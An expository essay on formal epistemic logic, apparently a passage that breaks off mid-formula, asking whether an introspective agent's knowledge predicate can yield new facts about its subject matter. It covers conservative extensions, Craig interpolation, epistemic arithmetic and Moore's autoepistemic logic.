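# Can an Agent Learn About the World by Describing Its Own Beliefs? Introspection Predicates and Conservativity in Formal Logic

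## An agent as a formal theory, and what it means to add a fact

Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence often model an agent as a theory, which is a set of axioms expressing what the agent believes about its surroundings, together with everything that follows from them. An introspective agent also has beliefs about its own beliefs. Its theory contains an extra symbol, usually K, for "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that", and axioms that govern the symbol. The question is whether the enlarged theory ever proves anything new about the surroundings.

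In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) describes a robot that has to stack a few blocks on a floor in some order. To plan its moves, it needs to know where the blocks are, so it starts with three axioms: On(black, floor), On(dotted, black) and On(white, floor). Then a fourth, striped block appears, and a user asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. No axiom covers the striped block, so the robot ought to ask where it is. But first it has to register that it does not know, and no sentence made only of "On" and the names of blocks can express ignorance. Bolander therefore adds K, which stands for "the robot knows that". The robot can now hold, for instance, K¬K On(striped, white), which means that it knows that it does not know the striped block to be on the white one.

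This is useful to the robot, which can now ask. But it hardly seems to be information about the striped block, and it would be surprising if the robot could use it to deduce where the block is. Whether it could depends on the axioms for K, and explaining how requires a few definitions.

### Theories, proofs and models

A language consists of names, function symbols and predicate symbols, plus the usual logical vocabulary ("not", "and", "if", "for all" and so on). A theory is a set of sentences in a language, called its axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, a law of logic, or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. The main rule is modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. The last sentence of a proof is a theorem, and a theory is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation.

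A model of a theory is a collection of objects, called its domain, together with an interpretation of every symbol that makes all the axioms true. Roughly, each arrangement of blocks that fits the robot's axioms gives a model. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, a sentence is a theorem exactly when it is true in every model. We can therefore show that a theory does not prove a sentence by describing one model in which the sentence is false. The striped block is on the floor in one model of the robot's axioms and on the white block in another, so the theory proves neither On(striped, floor) nor its negation.

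### Sentences as numbers

If K is a predicate, like On, it applies to names of objects. A theory that uses K needs names for its own sentences, and numbers can serve as those names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives a simple scheme in which each symbol has a number, such as 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". The sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Each number has only one prime factorization, so we can recover the expression from its number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and the expression 0′, the numeral for one (the stroke means "successor of").

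Operations on sentences now become operations on numbers. For example, an arithmetical function maps the number of any sentence to the number of its negation. An arithmetical relation holds among three numbers exactly when the third codes the sentence that follows by modus ponens from the sentences coded by the first two. The statement "sentence number y has a proof in this theory" also becomes a formula about numbers, the provability predicate Prov.

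An agent needs little arithmetic for this. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that for any set of numbers with a mechanical test of membership, there is a formula A(x) such that Q proves A(n) for each number n in the set and ¬A(n) for each number outside it. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is Q plus an induction axiom for every formula: if the formula is true of zero, and is true of the successor of every number it is true of, then it is true of all numbers.

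Bolander requires every agent's theory to include Q and to have a mechanical test for whether a sentence is an axiom. These requirements let the robot make general statements about its own knowledge. Let Neg(x, y) be the formula that relates the number of a sentence to the number of its negation. Then the single sentence ∀x∀y (Neg(x, y) → ¬(Kx ∧ Ky)) means that the robot never knows both a sentence and its negation.

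### Two ways to attach K

The older and more common operator approach, which goes back at least to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, does not use these names. K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. This approach usually defines truth using possible worlds, so that Kφ is true if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so an agent who knows one knows the other, however hard the equivalence is to see. Logicians call this logical omniscience.

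On the predicate approach, K applies to the name of a sentence, and Kφ is shorthand for K followed by the numeral that codes φ. Because K is a predicate of numbers, it can be true of the code of one sentence and false of the code of an equivalent one. More importantly, K can also apply to a variable. If K stands for belief and we add a predicate True, we can write "some of my beliefs are false" as ∃x (Kx ∧ ¬True(x)). An operator cannot attach to x, because x is a term and not a sentence. The operator approach can express "I believe φ, and φ is false" for any particular φ, but it cannot express the general statement, at least within first-order formalisms.

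Bolander chose predicates for this reason in 2003. Bolander later switched to operators and gave two reasons in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*: modal logics often require less computation, and they cannot express the self-referential sentences that make some predicate theories inconsistent. Bolander thought it was much harder to say whether lacking those sentences would limit agents with strong introspective abilities.

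### The axioms for K

So far K is only a symbol. The introspection axioms give it some of the properties of knowledge or belief. Bolander lists seven, each a scheme with one axiom for every choice of φ and ψ.

| Axiom | Form | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Kφ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true. |
| Known factivity | K(Kφ → φ) | The agent knows, for each sentence, that it knows the sentence only if the sentence is true. |
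| Knowledge of logic and arithmetic | Kφ, for every theorem φ of Q | The agent knows logic and elementary arithmetic. |
| Closure under modus ponens | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If the agent knows a conditional and its "if" part, it knows the "then" part. |
| No contradictory beliefs | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. |
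| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. |

Bolander calls these reflection principles, a term many logicians reserve for a narrower kind of axiom about proofs. If K means belief, factivity no longer holds, since beliefs can be wrong. Bolander finds the other six compatible with belief, although known factivity then describes a rather self-assured agent that believes, of each belief it holds, that the belief is true.

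Standard logics combine the modal versions of these axioms. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, describes S5 as the standard logic of knowledge and KD45 as the standard logic of belief. S5 has closure, factivity and negative introspection. KD45 replaces factivity with the ban on contradictory beliefs and adds positive introspection. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) still uses both.

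S5 does not need positive introspection as a separate axiom, as Ahrenbach's derivation shows. Suppose the agent knows φ. By factivity it cannot also know that it does not know φ, so ¬K¬Kφ is true. Negative introspection then gives K¬K¬Kφ. The contrapositive of negative introspection is ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, and the agent knows this conditional by necessitation, the S5 rule that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Closure then gives KKφ. Necessitation is much stronger than the table's knowledge of logic and arithmetic, because it also covers theorems about K itself.

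In a predicate theory, φ and ψ range over all sentences, including those that contain K, so some combinations of the seven schemes are inconsistent.

### Conservative extensions

Let T be a theory without K, such as the robot's axioms about blocks together with Q. Let T⁺ be T with K and some axioms for K added. An object-level sentence is a sentence in the language of T, so it is about the agent's subject matter and does not contain K. Cieśliński's *The innocence of truth* gives two definitions of a harmless addition. The definitions are meant for truth predicates, but they apply to any new symbol.

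In the proof form, T⁺ is a conservative extension of T if it includes T and every object-level sentence that T⁺ proves is already a theorem of T. In the model form, every model of T has an expansion that is a model of T⁺. An expansion keeps the domain and the interpretation of all the old symbols, and adds an interpretation of the new one. For any arrangement of blocks that T allows, one can then choose beliefs for the robot that make all the axioms for K true. If there are no axioms for K, then K can be true of any collection of sentence numbers, and each added axiom narrows the choice.

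The model form implies the proof form. Suppose that every model of T can be expanded to a model of T⁺, but T⁺ proves an object-level sentence ψ that T does not prove. By the completeness theorem, ψ is false in some model of T. That model has an expansion that is a model of T⁺. The expansion keeps the same domain and the same interpretation of every symbol in ψ, so ψ is still false. This contradicts the assumption that T⁺ proves ψ, since a theory's theorems are true in all its models.

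The reverse implication fails. Tait (2012), in *Question about Conservative Extensions*, gives a simple counterexample. T consists of all sentences true of the natural numbers, and the extension adds a name c with the axioms 0 < c, 1 < c, 2 < c, and so on. This proves no new theorem about numbers, because any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough natural number can serve as c in that proof. Yet the natural numbers cannot be expanded to satisfy all the axioms at once, since no natural number exceeds all the others. In the same exchange, Smorynski (2012) proposed starting from the theory of successor alone and adding addition. One model of the successor theory is the natural numbers followed by a single copy of the integers. This model cannot be expanded with addition, because doubling an element of the copy would have to give a result beyond the copy. Tait notes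 that the implication does hold if the domain may grow along with the language.

We can therefore show that K adds nothing by constructing expansions of models. To show that K adds something, we have to produce a new theorem, because a model that cannot be expanded does not settle the matter. The two forms of conservativity also differ outside toy cases. Cieśliński discusses a natural theory of truth over PA that is conservative in the proof form but not in the model form.

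### Outer and inner growth

Conservativity rules out outer growth, in which T⁺ proves new object-level sentences. The robot's theory can still undergo inner growth, in which T⁺ proves that the agent believes new object-level sentences. Theories of truth similarly distinguish what a theory proves from what it proves to be true. *Modality and Axiomatic Theories of Truth II* calls the Kripke-Feferman theory nonsymmetric because its inner and outer logic differ.

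Another of Bolander's examples has only inner growth. The theory includes K On(dotted, black) and K∀x∀y (On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)), so the robot knows that the dotted block is on the black one and that no two blocks are each on top of the other. K¬On(black, dotted) is not yet a theorem, although one expects the robot to know that the black block is not on the dotted one. If K is true only of the two sentences it is applied to in these axioms, both axioms hold but K¬On(black, dotted) is false.

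If we add closure and knowledge of logic, the robot knows that the general law implies its instance for these two blocks. Closure then gives K(On(dotted, black) → ¬On(black, dotted)), and a second use of closure gives K¬On(black, dotted). If T contains the two facts themselves, without the K, it already proved ¬On(black, dotted) before these additions, so the robot has learned nothing new about the blocks.

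Factivity turns inner results into outer ones, because a theory that proves Kφ then proves φ. If we add factivity and the axiom K On(striped, floor), the new theory proves On(striped, floor), which the old theory did not. Strictly speaking, this is outer growth, but we have simply told the robot where the block is by adding an axiom about what it knows. A fair comparison therefore starts from a T that already contains every fact the agent knows according to the axioms for K.

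### What the agent "already knows"

In everyday terms, the question is whether introspection can teach an agent something it did not already know, and "already know" can mean at least three things.

An agent's knowledge may mean what the agent has written down. Bolander counts φ as explicitly known if Kφ is an axiom, and as implicitly known if Kφ is a theorem but not an axiom. The terms come from Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). In Lorini's *In Praise of Belief Bases* (2018), an agent explicitly believes the sentences in its belief base, and implicitly believes whatever follows from them and from the common ground, which all the agents take for granted. In Lorini's example, each of two agents has p in its base, and the common ground includes "if p then q". Both agents therefore implicitly believe q, though neither base contains it. Real reasoners believe more than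 they have written down, but not everything that follows from it. Konolige's *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984) models a robot as an initial set of beliefs plus a deduction process that may miss some of the consequences.

On the written-down reading, almost any inference adds a fact. A robot that derives ¬On(black, dotted) and stores it has one more explicit belief, with or without introspection, but its set of theorems stays the same. Conservativity applies to the second reading, on which the agent already knows whatever follows logically. Several of the introspection axioms are plausible only on that reading. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025), where explicit knowledge requires awareness, factivity and positive introspection hold for explicit knowledge, but negative introspection fails. That failure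 seems right for the robot, since before anyone mentioned a striped block, it did not know where the block was and did not explicitly know that it didn't know.

The third reading concerns information in the agent's state, whether or not any sentence expresses it. Bolander separates the internal view, on which the theory is the agent's own reasoning mechanism, from the external view, on which it is an outsider's description of the agent. On the external view, one can credit even a thermostat with knowing that the heat must go on when it gets too cold, though the device contains no sentences. Suppose the robot's arm keeps a count of the blocks it has lifted in a memory cell that no axiom mentions. If introspection includes reading that cell, the robot's theory gains a theorem about what has happened to the blocks, even though the machine already held that information.

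### What belongs to "the external world"

For the robot, "the external world" most naturally means the blocks. But its theory also contains arithmetic, for coding, so its object-level sentences include statements about numbers. An extension that proves a new theorem of arithmetic and nothing new about blocks is therefore not conservative by the definition. Whether the robot has then learned about the world depends on whether one thinks numbers are real. Hartry Field held that mathematics is conservative over a suitable physical theory, and used this to argue against the reality of numbers; *more on conservative extension results* recounts his argument. On Field's view, the robot would learn nothing about what exists from the new theorem, though most mathematicians would call it a discovery.

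The agent's own machinery is harder to classify. A robot that does not introspect models only things outside itself, and Bolander points out that this clean separation between model and reality ends once the robot models itself too. Its memory cells are physical objects in the same room as the blocks. Its proofs are even harder to classify. "This theory does not prove 0 = 1" describes the robot's reasoning, but coding turns it into a statement about numbers that doesn't contain K, so it formally counts as an object-level sentence.

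Logicians deal with such choices by defining conservativity relative to a class of sentences. T⁺ is conservative over T for a class if T already proves every sentence in the class that T⁺ proves. The same theory can then be conservative for sentences about blocks but not for sentences about numbers.

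## Three proofs that pure self-description adds nothing

Suppose the robot gets K, the usual introspection axioms, and a complete and accurate list of what it knows and does not know about the blocks. Logicians have at least three ways to prove that it still cannot deduce where the striped block is. The proofs make different assumptions about K. It matters where each proof fails, because an agent can learn something from introspection only if none of them applies to it.

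### Separate vocabularies

Let W be the robot's axioms about blocks and S its axioms about itself, and suppose that no name, function symbol or predicate occurs in both. The interpolation theorem, which William Craig published in 1957, shows that almost nothing about blocks can follow from S.

As ten Cate and Comer (2025) state the theorem in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, if an implication φ → ψ is true in every model, then there is a sentence θ, called an interpolant, such that φ → θ and θ → ψ are also true in every model, and θ contains only non-logical symbols that φ and ψ share. In their example, φ means that there is a cat and that all cats are big and green, and ψ means that something big is a cat or a dog. "Green" occurs only in φ and "dog" only in ψ, so an interpolant can use neither word. One interpolant is "something is big and is a cat".

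Suppose that W and S together prove some sentence ψ about blocks. The proof uses only finitely many axioms. Let w be the conjunction of those from W, and s the conjunction of those from S. Then s → (w → ψ) is true in every model. The left side is in the vocabulary of S and the right side is in the vocabulary of W, so the interpolant θ has no non-logical symbols. It can still contain variables, quantifiers, connectives and the equals sign, which the Open Logic Project's *Craig's Interpolation Theorem* exempts from the shared-vocabulary condition. Such a sentence can only express how many things there are, for example "at least five things exist". S proves θ, and W together with θ proves ψ. So anything S helps the robot prove about blocks would also follow from W and a single fact about the size of the domain.

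S needs arithmetic to code sentences, so for every n it proves that at least n things exist. Suppose W contains the axiom that everything except the floor is on top of something, but leaves open whether anything exists besides the floor and three blocks. Then W and S together prove that some fourth thing is on top of something. W alone does not prove this object-level sentence, and the fourth thing may well be a number. If W instead contained the axiom that only the floor and the three blocks exist, W and S would contradict each other, although each is consistent by itself.

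Abraham Robinson proved that two theories are inconsistent together only if one proves a sentence in their shared vocabulary and the other proves its negation, so W and S could clash only in this way. Ten Cate and Comer apply this theorem to merging knowledge bases. Väänänen (2025), in *Interpolation in model theory*, sketches a proof that starts with a model of each theory, matches up their domains so that the shared symbols agree, and copies the remaining symbols from one model to the other. If the theories share no symbols, the domains only have to be the same size, and any one-to-one matching between them will do.

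Many-sorted logic avoids this problem by giving each kind of thing its own variables, so block variables range only over blocks and sentence variables only over sentences. "At least five things exist" is then no longer a sentence, though "at least five blocks exist" is. Ten Cate and Comer note that Feferman and Stern proved interpolation theorems for such languages, in which θ can only quantify over sorts that both sides share. If W and S share no sorts and no symbols, θ has nothing to quantify over and no symbols to use, so it must be either trivially true or contradictory. S proves θ, so if S is consistent, θ is trivially true and W proves ψ on its own. We can also show this without interpolation, because any model of W combined with any model of S is a model of both.

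On the predicate approach, this argument covers six of the seven introspection axioms in the earlier table. K On(striped, floor) is officially K followed by a numeral, and the numeral doesn't contain "On", so these six axioms use only K and arithmetic. The exception is factivity, Kφ → φ, because its second φ stands outside K and can contain the vocabulary of blocks. Any consistent selection from the other six proves nothing new about the blocks. The same is true if we add a list of what the robot knows and does not know, provided that the result is still consistent.

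This argument requires the robot to use arithmetic only to talk about sentences. If the robot also counts its blocks, numbers appear in both W and S, and the interpolant could be any sentence of arithmetic. The argument also does not apply to the operator approach, because K On(striped, floor) contains "On".

### Keeping every possible world

Factivity ties K to the vocabulary of blocks, so we need a proof that doesn't depend on keeping the two apart. If we treat K as an operator, we can give one using possible worlds. Let T be a consistent theory in propositional logic, where sentences are built from simple statements such as p and q using connectives but no quantifiers. T is the agent's information, so let the worlds the agent considers possible be all the models of T, and let Kφ be true if φ is true in all of them. T has at least one model because it is consistent.

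*Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, by Halpern and Lakemeyer, uses a convenient setup that goes back to Hector Levesque. A situation consists of the set of worlds the agent considers possible and the actual world. The actual world need not belong to the set, since the agent may be wrong. If the set is nonempty, the axioms of KD45 hold, and if it includes the actual world, the axioms of S5 hold too.

In our case the actual world can be any model of T, and the set contains all of them, so we get S5. Factivity holds because if φ is true in all the worlds, it is true in the actual world. Closure holds because if a conditional and its "if" part are true in all the worlds, so is its "then" part. Introspection holds because the truth of Kφ depends only on the set of worlds, not on which of them is actual. So if Kφ is true, it is true in every world in the set, and KKφ is true as well. If Kφ is false, it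 is false in every world in the set, and K¬Kφ is true.

We can now add a complete self-report. For every object-level sentence φ, the report includes Kφ if T proves φ and ¬Kφ if it doesn't. These statements are correct because φ is true in all models of T exactly when T proves it. The report also settles what the agent knows about its own knowledge. Halpern and Lakemeyer cite the well-known fact that, given both introspection axioms, an agent's beliefs about object-level sentences determine all its other beliefs.

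None of this changed the truth value of p, q or any other simple statement in any world. Every model of T therefore has an expansion that satisfies S5 and the complete report, so by the model form of conservativity, the agent learns nothing about its subject matter.

For example, let T have the single axiom "p or q". Of the four ways to assign truth values to p and q, T excludes only the one where both are false.

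| World | p | q | Kp | Kq | K(p or q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | true | true | false | false | true |
| Only p | true | false | false | false | true |
| Only q | false | true | false | false | true |

The agent does not know p, because p is false in the "only q" world, and it does not know q for the corresponding reason. "I do not know p" doesn't count against p, because each K column has the same value in all three worlds. Every statement in the report is therefore true in all three, and the report excludes none of them. Up to logical equivalence, there are only sixteen sentences about p and q, and T proves two of them, "p or q" and the tautology. The report therefore consists of two claims to knowledge and fourteen statements of ignorance. The axiom p → Kp would exclude the two worlds where p is true, but it is a bridge premise and not part of the report.

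In *All I Know*, Levesque compressed the report into one sentence by adding to the logic a way to say that a proposition is all the agent believes. In Halpern and Lakemeyer's notation, O(p or q) is true if the worlds the agent considers possible are exactly those where "p or q" is true. The admissions of ignorance then follow from what the agent knows. Suppose the agent knew p. Then the sentence "either p is true or neither p nor q is" would be true in every world it considers possible. The sentence would also be true in every world it excludes, because neither p nor q is true there. It would therefore be true in every conceivable world, but it is false where only q is true. So the agent does not know p. O(p or q) is itself true in all three worlds of the table, so it adds nothing about p and q either.

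For a propositional theory with finitely many axioms, a truth table is enough to write the report. Once T contains Q, no mechanical procedure lists exactly the sentences that T fails to prove, so an agent whose axioms must pass a mechanical test, as Bolander requires, can include part of the report among them but not all of it. The worlds cause no difficulty as long as K attaches only to complete sentences, not to formulas with free variables such as "x is even".

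Predicates are a bigger obstacle. With an operator, we can work out whether KKφ is true from whether Kφ is true, and whether Kφ is true from whether φ is true. Each step leaves a shorter sentence, so the process ends. A predicate theory contains sentences that refer to their own codes, and for these the process may not end. In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander (2012) points out that we can interpret an operator K as truth, so that Kφ is true whenever φ is, but cannot interpret a predicate this way.

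Alexander's substitute for predicates is to take any model of PA and let K be true of every sentence, so that the agent "knows everything", contradictions included. Closure holds because it only requires the agent to know certain sentences, and the agent knows them all. The axioms by which the agent knows logic and PA hold for the same reason, so all these together are conservative over PA. The same interpretation works for five of the seven axioms in the earlier table. Positive introspection and known factivity hold for the same reason as closure, and negative introspection holds because there is nothing the agent does not know. Only factivity and the ban on contradictory beliefs fail. An agent cannot learn anything about blocks or numbers from those five axioms, because an agent that believes everything satisfies them in every model. But this interpretation does not work for an agent that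 admits to not knowing something.

### Deleting every K

The first two arguments rely on models. The third, which is the simplest, works on the proofs themselves by deleting every K from a proof that contains it. This also requires K to be an operator rather than a predicate, because deleting K from Kx would leave a variable where there should be a sentence.

| Axiom | With K | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
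| Factivity | Kφ → φ | φ → φ |
| Closure under modus ponens | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | (φ → ψ) → (φ → ψ) |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | φ → φ |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | ¬φ → ¬φ |

Every entry in the last column is a tautology. Suppose the agent proves On(dotted, black), infers K On(dotted, black) by necessitation, and then returns to On(dotted, black) by factivity. Deleting K leaves repeated copies of On(dotted, black) and a conditional from that sentence to itself. The result has unnecessary steps, but it is still a proof of On(dotted, black), now without K.

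The best-known application is to epistemic arithmetic (EA), introduced independently by Stewart Shapiro and William Reinhardt in 1985. EA is PA plus an operator K with the axioms of the modal logic S4 (factivity, closure and positive introspection) and the rule of necessitation. Its induction axioms also cover formulas that contain K. According to *Realizability Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic* (Rin and Walsh 2015), Shapiro read K as "it is knowable that", and wanted a language for properties that things have because of what suitably idealized people can do or know. For example, K∃xφ(x) means that one can know that some number has the property φ, while the stronger ∃xKφ(x) means that one can know of some particular number that it has φ.

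Kurahashi and Okuda (2021), in *Disjunction and existence properties in modal arithmetic*, work through the deletion argument, which removes every K from a proof in EA, line by line. The axioms of PA contain no K, so they are unchanged. An induction axiom about a formula with K becomes an induction axiom about the formula without it, which PA also has. The S4 axioms become tautologies. Modus ponens steps remain valid, and necessitation, which leads from φ to Kφ, now leads from φ to φ. The result is therefore a proof in PA. If the last line of the original proof was an object-level sentence, it had no K to delete, so PA proves it too. EA is therefore conservative over PA.

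K still makes a difference in EA. Kurahashi and Okuda recount Shapiro's result that if EA proves Kφ ∨ Kψ, then it proves φ or it proves ψ. Together with conservativity, this means that for a sentence φ of arithmetic, EA proves "φ is knowable or its negation is knowable" only if PA already proves φ or its negation. But EA proves "φ or not φ" for every φ.

Deletion doesn't work for every introspection axiom. Provability logic, in which K means "there is a proof that", has the axiom K(Kφ → φ) → Kφ. Without the Ks, this becomes (φ → φ) → φ, which is equivalent to φ, so the theory would prove everything. For such cases, Kurahashi and Okuda replace each formula of the form Kφ with 0 = 0, which amounts to Alexander's agent that knows everything. A normal modal logic is a set of general schemes that includes closure and necessitation. By a theorem of David Makinson, for each consistent normal modal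 logic, at least one of the two replacements works, so PA plus any such logic is conservative over PA.

This includes S5. Kurahashi and Okuda cite Kosta Došen's proof that if we add S5 to PA, the theory proves Kφ ↔ φ for every φ. Roughly, the agent knows every true equation and inequation between particular numbers, and in S5 an agent that knows every instance of a generalization also knows the generalization, so its knowledge extends from the simplest sentences to all the others. So for every sentence of arithmetic, the theory proves that the agent knows either the sentence or its negation. It could hardly prove more about what the agent knows, yet it proves no sentence of arithmetic that PA doesn't already prove.

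### Admitting ignorance

Makinson's theorem covers only general schemes, and "I do not know p" is not one. If we add ¬Kp as an axiom, deleting K turns it into ¬p, which T may not prove. For the agent that knows only "p or q", deleting K from its report gives ¬p, ¬q and "p or q", which are inconsistent. Replacing Kp with a tautology also fails, since it turns ¬Kp into a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so we can't conclude anything from the deletion argument in these cases.

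That is a failure of the method, since the possible-worlds argument has already shown that the agent's report is harmless. In the "only p" world, p is true and Kp is false, so no argument that identifies knowledge with truth can describe it. Alexander meets the same limit in arithmetic. Let Ψ be a true sentence that PA cannot prove. To show that PA with the axiom ¬KΨ does not prove Ψ, Alexander reads K as truth, but only in models of PA where Ψ fails. This proves the result but not conservativity, because it leaves out the models where Ψ is true.

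Admissions of ignorance are less safe to add to EA, because some of them prove new theorems. EA allows K to attach to formulas with free variables, and Kurahashi and Okuda show by induction that EA proves x = y → K(x = y). The agent knows that 0 = 0, and if it knows that x = y, then by closure it knows that their successors are equal. They extend this to every formula stating that some number passes a given mechanical test, so if such a number exists, the agent knows that one does. Let φ be the sentence "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". EA already proves the bridge premise φ → Kφ, so adding the axiom ¬Kφ lets us derive ¬φ. By admitting that it does not know PA to be inconsistent, the agent becomes able to prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

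The situation is worse with S5 in place of S4. If PA proves neither Ψ nor its negation, an honest report should include both ¬KΨ and ¬K¬Ψ. But Kφ ↔ φ is a theorem for every φ, so these two statements contradict each other. The result that a complete report is harmless therefore applies to propositional theories, and to richer ones in which K attaches only to complete sentences.

The deletion proof can also fail when we add axioms about the agent's abilities. Logicians who work on EA often consider an epistemic version of Church's thesis: if one can know that for every number x there is a y that one can know bears relation A to x, then some computer program finds such a y for each x. After deletion, the axiom means that if every x has a y that bears relation A to it, some program finds such a y for each x. PA refutes this for some relations, such as the one where y is 1 if program number x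 halts and 0 if it doesn't.

Halbach and Horsten (2000), in *Two Proof-Theoretic Remarks on EA + ECT*, therefore use a different replacement, in which Kφ becomes "EA proves φ, and φ". They show that any arithmetical sentence EA derives from the thesis is also a theorem of PA plus proof-theoretic reflection, the scheme "if PA proves φ, then φ". This puts an upper limit on the outer growth. They left open whether PA alone is enough, in which case there would be no outer growth.

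### Epistemic arithmetic and intuitionistic arithmetic

Another theorem about EA has a confusingly similar name. Goodman (1984) proved it in *Epistemic arithmetic is a conservative extension of intuitionistic arithmetic*, answering a question that Shapiro had raised but left open. Intuitionistic arithmetic, also called Heyting arithmetic (HA), has the axioms of PA but a weaker logic, in which "φ or not φ" is not a law. An intuitionist asserts a disjunction only when there is a way to establish one side of it.

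Despite the paper's title, EA is not conservative over HA in the sense defined earlier. EA includes all of PA, so it proves that every program either halts or does not halt. HA does not prove this, although the sentence belongs to its language. Goodman's theorem is instead that HA proves a sentence exactly when EA proves its translation. The translation, which goes back to Gödel, expresses intuitionistic claims in terms of K. Inoué (2023), in *Epistemic systems and Flagg and Friedman's translation*, gives a version that leaves equations, "and", "or" and "there is" unchanged, and puts K in front of every conditional, negation and universal statement. Inoué also credits Grigori Mints with the theorem.

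Showing that EA proves the translation of every theorem of HA is fairly routine. The converse, that HA proves every sentence whose translation EA proves, is harder. Goodman interpreted EA in a version of S4 with infinitely long sentences and proved that every theorem of this system has a direct proof, one that uses no lemmas. HA can prove that a sentence is true if its interpretation has a direct proof, and Goodman combined these facts to prove the converse.

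Two years later, Flagg and Friedman found a much shorter proof, which translates EA into HA. They choose a sentence E to stand in for a contradiction, so that A → E replaces "not A". Logicians had long known how to embed classical logic in intuitionistic logic by inserting double negations, and Flagg and Friedman do the same with this substitute negation. For instance, an equation A becomes (A → E) → E. They do this for every E in a finite list, and translate KA as the double negation of the conjunction of all the versions of A. Roughly, a sentence is knowable if and only if it holds for every choice of E. If EA proves a sentence, then HA proves all the versions of it.

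To recover a given sentence A of HA, we let the list consist of A and all its parts. The key lemma, included in Inoué's exposition, is that the conjunction of all these versions of A's Gödel translation is equivalent to A in intuitionistic logic. In the simplest case, A is an equation and the list contains only A. The one version is then (A → A) → A, which is equivalent to A.

The deletion argument has already settled whether K helps EA to prove new theorems about numbers. Goodman's theorem instead limits what EA can prove to be knowable. The translation of "every program halts or does not halt" means that one can know that every program either halts or can be known not to halt. HA does not prove the original, so by Goodman's theorem EA does not prove the translation.

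## Inferring facts from what one does not believe

An agent that only reports what it knows and does not know learns nothing about its subject matter, as the possible-worlds proof shows. But an agent may also have a bridge premise, which is an axiom that links a specific belief state to a specific fact about the world. Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, include a 1983 paper in which Robert Moore asks what justifies the belief that one has no older brother. Moore did not remember a parent mentioning it, and had not pieced it together from evidence. The reasoning was instead:

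1. If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one.
2. I do not believe that I have an older brother.
3. Therefore, I do not have one.

Let b stand for "I have an older brother". The premises are b → Kb and ¬Kb, and ¬b follows. K means belief here, because introspection can reveal whether an agent believes b, but not whether it knows b. An agent with a false belief in b would also think it knew b.

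Of the four combinations of truth values for b and Kb, the premise b → Kb excludes only the one where b is true and Kb is false, and ¬Kb excludes the two where Kb is true. Either premise alone leaves b open, so adding just one of them to a theory without information about brothers is conservative. Adding both leaves only the case where b and Kb are both false, so the enlarged theory proves ¬b, an object-level sentence that the old theory did not prove.

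¬Kb means only that the agent does not know b, which does not by itself settle whether b is true. Inferring ¬b therefore also needs the bridge premise b → Kb. Factivity, Kb → b, could not replace this premise, because it only lets us infer b when the agent knows b.

Moore distinguishes this from default reasoning, in which we draw a plausible conclusion from inconclusive evidence. Someone who believes that most MIT graduates are eldest sons may infer that a particular graduate probably is one. That conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. In the brother argument, the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński also stress this point in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*. If Moore later discovers an older brother, then his earlier conclusion was false, but so was the bridge premise, since he had a brother without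 believing it.

After the discovery, Moore can accept b → Kb again, because Kb is now true. Moore compares K to words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. An agent that doesn't believe b can use b → Kb to infer ¬b, but the sentence is useless to an agent that already believes b. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Defaults*, nevertheless list "you would know it" among the reasons for adopting a default, with an older brother as an example. The two views are compatible if the agent thinks only that it would probably know. Moore accepts such mixed cases, for instance when someone claims to know about most of the birds that cannot fly.

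### Stable expansions

The agent infers ¬Kb from the fact that b is not among its beliefs. Ordinary rules of inference, such as modus ponens, depend only on which sentences are present, so new axioms can't remove old theorems. If an agent adds ¬Kb because it has not derived b so far, it may still derive b later. Moore's autoepistemic logic therefore defines the conditions a finished set of beliefs must meet instead of giving a procedure for reaching it.

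Let A be the agent's premises, which may contain K. Let Cn(X) be everything that follows from X in propositional logic, where each sentence of the form Kφ counts as a simple statement. A set of sentences E is a stable expansion of A if

E = Cn(A ∪ {Kφ : φ ∈ E} ∪ {¬Kφ : φ ∉ E}).

E appears on both sides of the equation, so we can't build E step by step. We guess a set E, add to the premises a correct report of what is and isn't in E, and check whether the consequences are exactly E.

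Every expansion is a stable set, a notion from Robert Stalnaker. A stable set contains all its logical consequences, contains Kφ whenever it contains φ, and contains ¬Kφ whenever it doesn't contain φ. The equation also requires the beliefs to have some basis in the premises, which stability alone doesn't require.

Moore proved that two stable sets with the same object-level sentences are identical. Marek, in *Stable Theories in Autoepistemic Logic*, added that every consistent set of object-level sentences that contains its own consequences is the object-level part of exactly one stable set. The main idea of the proof is that propositional logic can turn any sentence into a conjunction of clauses of the form

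G ∨ KH₁ ∨ … ∨ KHₘ ∨ ¬KHₘ₊₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬KHₙ,

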